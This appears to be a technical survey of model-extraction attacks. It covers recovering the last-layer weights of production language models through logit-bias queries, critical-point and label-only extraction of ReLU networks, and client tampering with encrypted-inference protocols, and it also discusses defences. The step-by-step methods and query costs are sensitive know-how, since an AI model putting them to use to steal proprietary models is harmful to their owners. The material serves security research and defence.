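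$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

Repeating this across the vocabulary gives every logit relative to $z_R$. The costs were low:

| Model | Hidden size $h$ | Cost of finding $h$ | Cost of recovering $W$ up to $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

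OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were right. For ada and babbage, the typical error in the recovered weights was below 0.001, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix. To measure this error, the researchers used the true weights to find the best $G$, which an outside attacker could not do.

Carlini and colleagues also proved that an attacker cannot recover $W$ itself. Transformers normalise the hidden state to a fixed length before later layers use it, and a rotation doesn't change lengths. Rotating the hidden state throughout the model, adjusting every layer that adds to it or reads from it, and undoing the rotation in $W$ therefore leaves all the logits the same. For LLaMA 7B, the rotation has about 8.4 million free numbers, while $W$ has 131 million entries. The attack in the table leaves more undetermined, because it does not determine the 16.8 million entries of $G$.

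Normalisation can also help the attacker narrow $G$ from an arbitrary matrix to a rotation. Hidden states of fixed length lie on a sphere, and $W$ turns the sphere into an ellipsoid whose shape the attacker can measure. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested this on a toy model with $h = 64$ and recovered $W$ up to a rotation (or reflection), with an error of about $6 \times 10^{-16}$, which is as precise as ordinary computer arithmetic allows.

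Even the hidden size that the attack finds is only the number of dimensions the model uses in practice, which is not always its full hidden size. For GPT-2 Small, an older open model, the attack returned 757 instead of 768 because the other 11 directions were lost to rounding in low-precision arithmetic. An owner can also make the attack overestimate this size. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions by adding columns to $W$ and feeding them weak random noise.

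There is no obvious way to extend this attack to the layers below. Khilar argues that the obstacle is ambiguity rather than a missing technique. In a toy model whose inputs covered only 8 of 64 possible directions, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output. An attacker therefore could not recover the original matrix, but might still find an equivalent one. Real transformers may use more of their available directions, and researchers have only begun to classify their symmetries.

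Rounded weights might remove some of the ambiguity. Companies often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, which allows only 16 or 256 values. Almost any rotation would produce weights outside this set, so Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could search for the one version of $W$ that fits. The search is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier. Even then, the order of the columns would remain unknown, because reordering them produces no new values.

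After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. One defence the paper proposes is to forbid customers from combining a logit bias with log-probabilities in the same query. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it, because an attacker can adjust the biases until another token becomes the most likely and infer the logits from the biases needed. Removing the logit bias would block all the attacks in the paper, but customers use it to control which words a model produces.

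### What an equivalent copy lacks

A functionally equivalent network is as good as the original for theft, adversarial examples and confidence-based membership inference, because all three depend only on the function the network computes.

Jagielski and colleagues mention that an attacker could also inspect the copy's hidden layers for attributes that the victim learned unintentionally, such as gender in a network trained to estimate age. This inspection is valid if the copy differs from the victim only in the order and scale of its units, because each unit then carries the same information as its counterpart. Other equivalent copies can be misleading. *Not all solutions are created equal* adds units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, which change the hidden layer but not the output. An attacker who found gender encoded in such a unit would not learn whether the victim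 encodes it.

The differences also matter if the attacker continues training. The two versions of the example unit, $2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(6x-2)$, both return 4 at $x = 1$. Suppose gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 is used to raise that output. After one step, the first version becomes $2.2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(3.2x-0.8)$ and returns 5.28, while the second becomes $1.4\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(6.1x-1.9)$ and returns 5.88. The attacker can still train the copy successfully, but cannot expect it to change as the owner's model would under the same training. Updates to the owner's weights would also be useless for a copy whose units are in a different order, because they would be applied to the wrong units.

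A model's owner can use the order of its units as evidence of how a suspected copy was made. If the copy has the same parameters in the same order, the copier almost certainly had access to more than the model's predictions, unless both models started from the same public weights.

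## Recovering a functionally equivalent network

As the input to a ReLU network moves in one direction, each logit changes at a constant rate until the input reaches a critical point, where a unit switches on or off and the slope changes. To extract a functionally equivalent network, the attacker finds these points and calculates each unit's weights from the change in slope. This mostly involves solving equations and requires no training data.

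### One hidden layer, step by step

Jagielski and colleagues built the first practical attack of this kind on neural networks. It works on networks with a single hidden layer that has fewer units than the network has inputs, and it needs logits with full 64-bit precision. The steps are easiest to follow on a tiny victim with two inputs and two hidden units (an equal number is enough here):

$$O(x,y) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-6y+3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-4).$$

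The attacker picks a random line through the input space and follows the output along it. Each unit's input changes at a constant rate along the line, so it crosses zero exactly once, unless the line is parallel to the unit's boundary. Along the line $y=0$, the example's output bends at $x=-1$, where the first unit switches on, and at $x=4$, where the second does.

To locate a bend, the attacker measures the slope at both ends of an interval and extends the two straight pieces until they meet. If a query at the meeting point returns the predicted value, the interval almost certainly contains only one bend, at that point. Otherwise the attacker splits the interval and tries again. Once an interval contains a single bend, a few queries locate it to more than 20 bits of precision, whereas repeated halving would need about one query per bit.

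The attacker numbers the units in the order the line meets them, but any other numbering would work as well because of the order symmetry.

Next, the attacker steps a little to either side of the critical point $(-1, 0)$, along each input in turn, and compares the slopes. Every other unit stays on or off as it was, so its contribution cancels. The change in slope is therefore the weight into the switching unit times the weight out of it, which is 6 (3 × 2) along $x$ and 12 (6 × 2) along $y$. Dividing one product by the other cancels the shared outgoing weight and shows that the weight on $y$ is twice the weight on $x$. The attacker can choose the unit's scale freely, so they set the first weight to 1.

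So far the attacker knows only the sizes of the weights, because the comparison does not show on which side the unit is active. A step along both inputs at once gives the relative sign. The slope changes by 6, but it would change by 18 if the two weights had the same sign, so their signs are opposite. The weights are either $(1, -2)$ or $(-1, 2)$. The unit's total input is zero at the critical point, so its bias is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

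The attacker must still determine the last sign, which, unlike the scale, can't be chosen freely. To do this, the attacker moves in a direction that changes only this unit's input. In the example, $(1,-1)$ is such a direction because it leaves $x+y$ unchanged. The output changes only when the attacker moves forwards, so the unit is active on that side and its weights are $(1,-2)$. Such a direction generally doesn't exist when there are more hidden units than inputs.

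Once the first layer is known, the output is a weighted sum of known quantities. Least squares, a standard way of fitting linear equations, gives the outgoing weights and the output bias. The finished copy is

$$\hat{O}(x,y) = 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2y+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-4),$$

which equals the victim on every input. If the victim had a dead unit, it would cause no bend, and the copy would simply lack it.

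Jagielski and colleagues tried the attack on classifiers of handwritten digits. The figures are averages over five networks of each size.

| Parameters | Queries | Same label on the 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 150,000 | 100% |
| 25,000 | 300,000 | 100% |
| 50,000 | 600,000 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1.2 million | 99.98% |

The attack uses about 12 queries per parameter. It recovered the first layer's weights to an average precision of 23 bits, or about seven decimal digits. It works equally well on inaccurate classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it reproduced every test-set prediction of victim networks with fewer than 200,000 parameters, although the best of these networks was right only 40% of the time.

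The errors in larger networks came from occasional bad slope estimates, about one in 10,000. Each bad estimate corrupted one weight and also the unit's bias, which the attacker calculated from that weight. A wrong bias affects the unit on every input. To repair this, Jagielski and colleagues kept the recovered first-layer weights fixed and trained the remaining parameters on the victim's outputs. In the worst case they mention, a network with 128 hidden units, this raised agreement from 80% to 99.75%. That network cannot be one of the five behind the 99.98% average, because its 80% agreement would have lowered the average to 96% or less. After this repair, copies of networks with 400,000 parameters reached 99.31% agreement, and every adversarial example built on the copies also worked on the victims.

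### Networks that no attack can copy cheaply

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some networks require an enormous number of queries. Their construction starts with a "tent" made of three ReLU units, all looking at the same pixel $x_i$:

$$T(x_i) = \frac{2}{b-a}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_i-\tfrac{a+b}{2}\big)\Big].$$

The tent is zero outside the interval from $a$ to $b$ and rises to 1 in the middle. (The published proof omits the factor of 2. Without it, the finished network would return zero everywhere as soon as it used two or more pixels.) A unit in the next layer combines the tents of $k$ pixels:

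$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(T(x_1) + \dots + T(x_k) - (k-1)\big).$$

This is positive only if all $k$ pixels are inside their intervals, so the network returns zero except in one small box. If each pixel can take $p$ values, there are $p^k$ separate places for the box. A query that returns zero rules out only one of them, so the attacker may need about $p^k$ queries. With the 256 values of ordinary image pixels, four pixels require up to 4.3 billion queries and ten about $10^{24}$.

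The theorem applies to functional equivalence, not fidelity. In the four-pixel case, a copy that always returns zero would be wrong on only one input in 4.3 billion, so its fidelity on random images would be almost perfect.

Jagielski and colleagues proved that checking equivalence is NP-hard using the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. For example, the numbers might be 3, 5, 9 and 14. One network always returns zero. The other has four inputs, each 0 or 1, that select numbers from the set, and it applies a tent-shaped function that is positive only if the selected numbers add up to the target. If the target is 12, the networks differ because 3 + 9 = 12, but if it is 13, no selection works, so they are equivalent. Checking all 16 selections of four numbers is easy, but 40 numbers have about a trillion selections, and no known method is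 fast in every case.

Attacks still succeed because the networks they target are not built this way and their assumptions exclude the worst cases. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's boundary runs through the whole input space, so almost any line crosses it, and the output bends at the crossing. In the box network, a unit that is off nearly everywhere hides the first layer. The subset-sum network is hard to check only because its inputs must be 0 or 1. If the target were 12, an attacker who could submit fractions would see three bends along almost any line, at totals of 11.5, 12 and 12.5. But deep networks can contain units that are almost always off, which have caused trouble for every later attack.

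### Peeling off one layer at a time

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues extended the method to deeper networks by treating it as codebreaking, with the weights as the secret key. They also gave equivalence a tolerance. Two models $f$ and $g$ are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set $S$ of inputs if

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x)-g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed in the output, and $\delta$ is the share of inputs on which the copy may exceed it. Exact equivalence is the case where both are zero. For $\delta = 10^{-9}$, Carlini and colleagues estimated $\varepsilon$ by comparing the two models on a billion random inputs. For $\delta = 0$, the error limit must hold for every input, so they matched the copy's units with the victim's and added up the largest error each layer could cause. This gives an upper limit on $\varepsilon$.

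Measuring the worst error in a copy's scores is a much stricter test than comparing labels. On a network with one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters, the reported worst error was about 34 for the older attack and about 0.00000004 for the newer one. The test apparently included inputs far outside the range of real images, which makes the older attack's error look worse. Still, the result shows that a copy can agree on almost every test label while its scores are badly wrong on other inputs.

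In a deep network, a random line meets bends caused by units in every layer, and the attacker doesn't know which layer caused each bend. Carlini and colleagues first treat every bend as if a first-layer unit had caused it and calculate the weight ratios. Two bends caused by the same first-layer unit give the same ratios, but two caused by the same deeper unit almost never do, because the path from the input to that unit changes whenever an earlier unit switches. Ratios that appear more than once therefore belong to the first layer.

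Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, it can calculate the second layer's inputs for any network input and repeat the attack there. But it cannot change one hidden value at a time, so it makes small random changes to the network input and solves a system of linear equations. On average, half of the first-layer units are off at any given point, and the attacker learns nothing there about the weights leading out of those units. It therefore has to combine partial results from several critical points of the same second-layer unit.

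Rounding errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer becomes $10^{-4}$ in the second, which can make the third unrecoverable. To prevent this, the attacker uses the rough weight estimates to predict where a unit's other critical points are, finds their true positions nearby, and solves for the weights again. This typically cuts the relative error from $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$ or better.

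The remaining obstacle was finding the sign of each unit. When a hidden layer is wider than the input, no direction isolates a single unit, so the attack had to try every combination of signs in the layer, about a million for 20 units and about $10^{77}$ for 256. The largest victim network with more than one hidden layer had 4,020 parameters.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this obstacle in 2023 with a test called the neuron wiggle. At a critical point, the attacker makes a small change to the input that affects the target unit as much as possible and the other units as little as possible, then makes the opposite change. On the active side, the change passes through the unit to the output, and on the inactive side the ReLU blocks it. The side with the larger change in output is therefore probably the active one. Other units sometimes hide the effect, so the attacker takes a majority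 vote over 200 critical points. Together with separate methods for the first and last hidden layers, the test found all 2,048 signs in a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units, in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

That network has about 1.2 million parameters, but the experiment tested only sign recovery. Foerster and colleagues joined the two methods into one program and found that measuring the weights now took nearly all the running time. They extracted a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. Depth hindered extraction much more than size did. In a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of only 16 units each, after 36 hours the program had recovered 6 of the 16 units in the fourth layer and none in the eighth.

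Earlier full extractions of deep networks targeted networks trained on random data. Networks trained on a real task contain many rarely active units. To measure all the weights into a deeper unit, the attacker needs critical points at which each unit in the previous layer is active, and these are hard to find for units that rarely are. The attack's speed and accuracy also depend on its random choices. When Foerster and colleagues attacked the second layer of one network four times with different random choices, one run took 54 seconds and made no mistakes, while the others took over 1,000 seconds each and got 4, 5 and 10 units wrong.

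Mistakes do a lot of damage because each layer's recovery depends on the one before. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 units, one wrong sign in the second layer reduced the copy's accuracy, apparently measured as agreement with the original, to 94.5%. Five wrong signs reduced it to between 55% and 68%, and 28 wrong signs reduced it to about 27%. The wiggle fails mostly on units that closely resemble others in their layer, and for many of these more votes don't help. Foerster and colleagues suggest extracting the next layer once for every combination of the doubtful signs, since a wrong combination soon produces contradictions. They found at most ten doubtful or wrong signs in a layer, which would mean up to 1,024 parallel attempts.

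### When the service returns only labels

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) showed that returning only labels does not, in principle, prevent functionally equivalent extraction. Jagielski's and Carlini's teams had both written that it would defeat their own attacks. The target networks have a single output, and the label is "yes" if that output is positive. The attacker starts with one input labelled "yes" and one labelled "no", and repeatedly halves the distance between them until it reaches the decision boundary, where the output is zero. Close to that point the boundary is flat, and the attacker can use its direction to recover the combined weights of the units active there. In a network of $n$ units, $n+1$ suitable combinations of active units determine all the parameters.

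Labels don't reveal the overall scale of the output, so the goal becomes $\hat{O}(x) = c \cdot O(x)$ for some fixed $c > 0$. The two models then always give the same label.

Chen and colleagues report extracting networks with up to 100,000 parameters, each within several hours on a single processor core. By their own estimate, however, the computation grows as $n \cdot 2^{n^2+n+k}$ for $n$ units in $k$ hidden layers, which already exceeds $2^{111}$ steps for ten units. Most of the 100,000 parameters must therefore have come from very wide inputs feeding only a few units.

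*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes a label-only method that a team including Carlini presented at Eurocrypt 2025. The method scales only polynomially with the network's size, but on trained networks the team tested the sign-recovery step using a program with access to the victim's internals. The team later ran the complete attack through labels alone on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 units, whose specially arranged weights made the signs easier to find.

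Ito and colleagues completed a label-only attack on ordinary trained networks. It works because a decision boundary bends wherever a unit switches. The attacker finds a point on the boundary between two labels, follows the boundary until it bends, and measures its direction on both sides. For a first-layer unit, the incoming weights must be a combination of these two directions. Several bends caused by the same unit determine its weights up to scale and sign.

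To find each unit's sign, earlier methods had to follow the boundary further, which takes many more queries. Ito and colleagues instead compare the two sides of the bends they already have. On the side where the unit is active, its weights contribute to the boundary's direction, so they tend to align more closely with it. They tested this on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, after supplying the correct weights apart from the signs. With 50 bends per unit, the comparison found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers, while the Eurocrypt method found 337 from the same bends.

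Some weights are hard to measure regardless of the attacker's resources. If an earlier unit is off at every point where a later unit switches on or off, the later unit's critical points can't be used to find the weight between them, even though both units may be active together on other inputs. Ito and colleagues recover such weights from the boundaries of units in the layer after the later unit.

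Their complete attack worked on four networks with hidden layers of 16 units, trained on handwritten digits or Fashion-MNIST. Each network had only about 14,000 parameters. The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and 106 billion for each with six. At Clarifai's price of $1.20 per thousand queries, that would cost about $6.4 million and $127 million per network.

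### Convolutional networks and smooth activations

The attacks so far assume that the attacker knows the architecture. In a network where every unit connects to the whole previous layer, the architecture is just the number and width of the layers, and researchers already have methods for finding these. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, have more details for an attacker to find. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at many positions in the image. Its designer chooses the kernel's size, how far it moves between positions, and how to handle the edges. A pooling step often follows, which keeps only the largest or the average value in each small window.

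*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recovered weights reveal a convolutional layer's kernel size, stride and padding. A unit connected to a 5-by-5 patch of a 28-by-28 image has 25 nonzero weights out of 784, arranged in a square. The side of the square is the kernel size, and the distance between the squares of neighbouring units is the stride. If squares are cut off at the edge of the image, the network pads its images with zeros.

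Max pooling adds a new kind of critical point, where two values in a window tie for the maximum. The slope change there reveals the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel. The largest shift is one step less than the width of the window.

Liu and colleagues combined this with existing attacks that recover the weights, either from raw outputs or from labels alone. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested. The main victim networks were small, with two convolutional layers followed by one or two fully connected layers.

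Smooth activation functions such as tanh are a more serious obstacle because they have no critical points. Leaky ReLU and PReLU have a sharp bend, so they allow similar attacks. By Fefferman's theorem, a tanh network's outputs can still determine its weights, but critical-point methods cannot recover them. Carlini and colleagues considered this a minor limitation in 2020 because, they said, all state-of-the-art models used piecewise linear functions, though the language model GPT-2 already used GELU, a smooth function.

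### How equivalent the copies are

The table compares the attacks. All of them assume ReLU units and, except for the last, a known architecture.

| Attack | Largest victims | Answers needed | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 400,000 parameters, 1 hidden layer | Logits | All layers, with some training |
| Carlini and colleagues | 100,480 parameters, 1 hidden layer; 4,020 with 2; 1,110 with 3 | Raw output | All layers |
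| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 1.2 million parameters, 8 hidden layers | Raw output or probabilities | Signs only |
| Foerster and colleagues | 16,721 parameters, 2 hidden layers | Raw output | All layers |
| Chen and colleagues | 100,000 parameters, probably few units | Labels, two classes | All parameters, up to scale |
| Ito and colleagues | About 14,000 parameters, 6 hidden layers | Labels | All units except dead and almost dead ones |
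| Liu and colleagues | 2 convolutional layers, 1 or 2 fully connected | Raw output or labels | Architecture and parameters |

All of these papers aim at functional equivalence, but they define it differently. Ito and colleagues call two classifiers $\epsilon$-functionally equivalent if they give the same label with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ on a chosen distribution of inputs. This is the same as fidelity measured by label agreement. Their copies agreed with the victims on 98.477%, 99.744%, 99.948% and 100% of 100,000 random inputs. The first copy disagreed with its victim on about 1.5% of those inputs, so it is not functionally equivalent in the original sense.

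The inputs were also random noise, drawn from a normal distribution, although the victim networks had learned to classify images of digits and clothes. A network may give most noise inputs the same few labels, which would make agreement easier, and networks that agree on noise may not agree on real images.

The recovered weights are better evidence. After matching the units and adjusting for scale, Ito and colleagues found that the weights into each recovered hidden unit differed from the true ones by less than 0.00001. No substitute trained on the victim's answers matches the true weights nearly that closely. Ito and colleagues suggest that the labels still differ because of numerical errors and missing units, but the copy with the lowest agreement had all 64 of its victim's hidden units. Of the two explanations, only numerical errors could apply to that copy, perhaps in the biases or the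 last layer, which the published weight comparison doesn't cover.

The $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition is stricter about scores, but it also permits rare failures unless $\delta$ is zero. In the four-pixel box network, the box covers about 0.23 billionths of the input space. A copy that always returns zero is therefore $(0, 10^{-9})$-functionally equivalent to it, and a test on a billion random inputs would miss the box about 79% of the time. Only the error limits that Carlini and colleagues calculated for $\delta = 0$ cover every input in the tested range. These limits can be hard to obtain. For some copies that passed the billion-input test with errors below $2^{-45}$, they could not match the copy's units to the original's, and they suspected that the networks had symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling units.

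Missing units raise the same problem. Leaving out a dead unit is harmless, but Ito and colleagues also leave out almost dead units, which are active on at most 1% of random inputs. The two victims with six hidden layers had four dead or almost dead units between them. Losing an almost dead unit may hardly affect average agreement, but the copy can be wrong whenever that unit would have been active. The box network is an extreme case because its only interesting behaviour comes from one almost dead unit. Units that are almost always active are less of a problem, because they act like a linear step that the next layer can absorb.

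### Defences and replies

Critical-point attacks depend on tiny differences between a model's scores, which its owner can try to obscure, for example by rounding. If the scores are rounded to three decimals, a slope measured over a step of 0.01 can be off by 0.1, which makes the weight ratios useless. A longer step would reduce the error but might cross another unit's boundary.

The label-only attacks suggest that rounding the scores would not prevent extraction. A label is a very coarse rounding of the scores, yet an attacker can locate the point where it changes as precisely as the service's input precision allows. The same should work for rounded scores, which change at many more points. Rounding still increases the number of queries needed. Jagielski and colleagues needed about 12 queries per parameter with full logits, whereas Ito and colleagues needed about 390,000 with labels, though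 for deeper networks.

This reply assumes that the service accepts inputs with many decimal places and computes with high precision internally. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the full range, which is far too coarse for these measurements. A service that accepts only such files therefore has some protection that the experiments did not test.

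Random noise is harder to remove than rounding. According to Foerster and colleagues, a wiggle typically changes the output by about $10^{-9}$. If the service adds independent noise of about 0.001 to each answer, the attacker would have to average around $10^{12}$ answers to detect that change. Larger wiggles would need fewer repetitions but disturb other units more. The owner could also add the same noise whenever an input recurs, so that repeating a query reveals nothing new. Noise of about 0.001 would hardly matter to most customers.

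Carlini and colleagues also suggest detecting the attack. Its queries look unusual because they often include long series of nearly identical inputs, which need not resemble real pictures. The number of queries alone may raise suspicion, especially when the attacker sees only labels.

Owners could also train networks to be harder to extract. When Foerster and colleagues moved a unit's weights closer to those of its neighbours, the wiggle test gave the wrong sign with high confidence. An owner might therefore train the units in a layer to have similar weights. The attacker could respond by trying both signs for each doubtful unit, but 40 such units in a layer would give about a trillion combinations. Methods that don't use the wiggle, such as Ito and colleagues' comparison of directions, might avoid the problem. The defence would also waste part of the network's capacity, because some units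 would do nearly the same thing.

By chance, ordinary training makes some networks slower to extract than others. Foerster and colleagues trained two digit classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, that differed only in their random seed. Measuring the second layer's weights took about 8 minutes on average for one and 77 minutes for the other. An owner could train several versions and deploy the one that takes longest to extract, but a ninefold delay would not stop a patient attacker.

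## How encrypted inference can make exact recovery possible

Some services compute on encrypted inputs to protect their customers' data. Several of them rely on the client to handle hidden values during the computation, and a client who tampers with those values can measure the victim model's parameters in their original order and scale.

*GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) explains the purpose of encrypted inference with the example of a hospital that has trained a network to detect an eye disease in retinal images. If the hospital gives the network away, it can no longer charge for it, and the parameters may reveal something about the patients in the training data. If it runs an online service instead, customers have to send it their private images, which the hospital may not want to receive because it could be liable for a data breach. Encrypted inference lets the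 customer get a diagnosis without the hospital learning anything about the image.

Cryptographers have two main tools for encrypted inference. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers that it cannot read. The server can add these numbers and multiply them by known weights fairly quickly, and a linear layer requires no other operations. ReLU is harder to compute this way, so an early system, CryptoNets, replaced it with squaring, but still took 297.5 seconds to return an answer from a digit classifier. The other tool, secure two-party computation, can handle ReLU, but the two parties have to exchange a lot of data. Hybrid protocols use homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and two-party computation for the nonlinear ones. One of these, Gazelle, by Juvekar and colleagues, took 0.03 seconds on the same digit classification task.

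### One layer of a hybrid protocol

Take the network $2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1)$ and a client whose input is $x = 1$. The protocol works with whole numbers that wrap around at some limit. With a limit of 1,000, the number after 999 is 0, and 999 stands for −1. (Real protocols use a much larger limit and multiply every weight by a factor such as $2^{18}$ before rounding it, so that fractions survive.) One layer then runs as follows:

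1. The client encrypts 1 and sends it to the server.
2. The server applies its weight and bias to the encrypted number. It now holds an encryption of $y = 3 \cdot 1 - 1 = 2$, which it cannot read.
3. The server picks a random mask, say 637, subtracts it under encryption and sends the result to the client. The client decrypts it and finds 2 − 637 = −635, which wraps around to 365.
4. The client and server compute ReLU together. In Gazelle they use a garbled circuit, a scrambled logic circuit that one party prepares and the other evaluates without seeing the values inside. The circuit adds 365 and 637, applies ReLU to the result, and splits the answer, $z = 2$, into two new numbers, say 854 for the client and 148 for the server.
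5. The client encrypts 854 and sends it back. The server adds 148 under encryption, which gives it an encryption of 2, the input to the next layer.

The numbers 365 and 637 are secret shares of $y$. They add up to 1,002, which wraps around to 2. Neither share reveals anything alone, because every mask is equally likely and the client would have been just as likely to see 365 for any other value of $y$. After the last layer, the two parties compute the label together, and only the client learns it.

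A client that follows these steps sees random numbers and the final answer, so it learns no more about the parameters than a customer of a plaintext service would. Gazelle does reveal some of the architecture to the client, including the number of layers and the size of each, but it hides the kernel sizes and strides of convolutional layers.

This guarantee is called semi-honest security because it holds only if both parties follow the protocol. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) repeats an argument that it is reasonable to assume this of the server but not of the client, because a reputable company usually runs the server, whereas anyone can be one of its thousands of clients. Even so, a survey, *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), finds the semi-honest assumption throughout work on encrypted language models, and *OptiPrime* (2026), a recent hybrid protocol, also makes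 it.

### Adding to a hidden value

If the client enters 366 instead of 365 in step 4, the shares add up to 3 after wrapping around. The circuit then applies ReLU to 3, and the network outputs 6 instead of 4. The client can also change 854 before encrypting it in step 5, which shifts the value after the ReLU. Chen and Fan point out that a client can use these two methods to shift the inputs and outputs of every nonlinear layer by any amount, without knowing their values.

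The server cannot detect the tampering because the client's share enters the circuit scrambled and comes back encrypted. The server also doesn't know what $y$ should be, since $y$ depends on the client's private input. The same encryption that protects honest customers also prevents the server from looking for queries that don't resemble real pictures, as a plaintext service can.

*Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* gives the example of a client who breaks the rules by refusing to send data. The computation stops, but everyone's data stays private. A client who shifts a share does more harm, because the computation finishes normally and returns an answer that depends on the shift.

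### Why shifts break the symmetries

Plaintext queries cannot distinguish equivalent parameter settings, but shifts are a new kind of query, and the answers to them can differ.

The networks $2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(6x-2)$ both return 4 at $x = 1$. If the client adds 1 before the ReLU, they return

$$2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2+1) = 6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(4+1) = 5.$$

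The client adds the same amount to a hidden value that is 2 in one network and 4 in the other, so the effect depends on the victim's scale. An attacker on a plaintext service has no such added amount to measure the scale against.

Shifts also reveal the order of the units. Let the victim be $2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which returns 5 at $x = 1$. If the client adds 1 to the first hidden value, the output rises to 7 when the unit with weight 3 is first and to 6 when it is second.

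For a network with one hidden layer that returns logits, one can show that almost nothing stays ambiguous. Let $\delta_i$ be the client's shift before the ReLU of unit $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ its shift afterwards. The output is

$$\beta + \sum_i v_i\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + b_i + \delta_i) + \varepsilon_i\big].$$

Raising $\varepsilon_i$ by 1 changes the logits by $v_i$, which gives the client the unit's outgoing weights. If these are not all zero, the slope of the logits with respect to $\delta_i$ changes at $\delta_i = -(w_i\cdot x + b_i)$. The client can find this point for $d+1$ suitable inputs $x$ and solve for the unit's incoming weights and bias. Two parameter settings that give the same logits for all inputs and all shifts must therefore be identical, except for the incoming weights and biases of units whose outgoing weights are all zero.

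The argument depends on the server using the same order and scale for every query. *Quantum-secure multiparty deep learning* (2024) proposes that the server change both at random each time it sends out the weights, so that a client cannot combine what it learns from different queries. The client also recovers only the order and scale that the server uses in the protocol, so if the owner reordered and rescaled the network once before deploying it, the client would recover the deployed version, not the one that came out of training.

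### Seeing hidden values without changing them

A client who can read hidden values can sometimes recover a layer's weights without tampering with those values. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) explains that anyone who sees enough inputs and outputs of a linear layer can solve for its weights. *CRISP*, by Fang, Zheng and Gu, used least squares to recover the weights of a fully connected layer in a small image classifier, with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

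Some protocols let the client see hidden values so that it can compute the nonlinear functions itself, which is much faster. The server protects the weights by shuffling the values into a new random order for every query. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke this defence on two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. Their client sends the same prompt repeatedly. Rounding inside the protocol adds random errors of only about $2^{-18}$ to the hidden values, so each run returns nearly the same numbers in a different order, and the client can match them by size. It then puts all the runs into one common order and solves for the weights. The researchers estimate that the queries would cost about a dollar at commercial prices.

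This client sees the hidden values themselves, so it learns their scale but not their true order. The matrix it recovers is therefore the victim's with its rows and columns rearranged. The plaintext attack on OpenAI's models left far more ambiguity, because it recovered the last layer's weights only up to an arbitrary $h \times h$ matrix.

The attack also recovered the weights only approximately. The stolen GPT-2 had a perplexity of 47.92, compared with 21.11 for the original. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At most six minutes of further training reduced the stolen model's perplexity to 21.15. Li and colleagues assume that the client follows the protocol, and say the attack would be trivial for a client who could change the hidden values.

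### Tampering with a service that returns logits

In 2021 Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues published an attack by a client that alters the values it sends during encrypted inference, along with MUSE, a protocol designed to resist it. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues write in *SIMC* that the attack lets a malicious client extract the server's whole model. Xu and colleagues add that it needs far fewer queries than the best attacks on plaintext services.

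Chen and Fan describe how it works. The client chooses shifts that make the whole network linear, then solves for the parameters from the logits. To see how shifts can do this, suppose the client adds a large number $C$ before a ReLU and subtracts it afterwards:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y + C) - C = y \qquad \text{if } y \ge -C.$$

The unit now passes its input through unchanged. If the client does this to every unit, the network becomes linear, and the attacker no longer has to search for critical points or work out signs. A large negative shift switches a unit off, so the client can also choose which units stay active.

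Each answer contains one logit per class, so it gives one equation per class. Chen and Fan state that the attack needs $1/n_c$ queries per parameter, where $n_c$ is presumably the number of classes. The toy digit classifier, with 12,730 parameters and ten classes, would then take about 1,300 queries, compared with roughly 150,000 for Jagielski and colleagues' plaintext attack on a network of that size.

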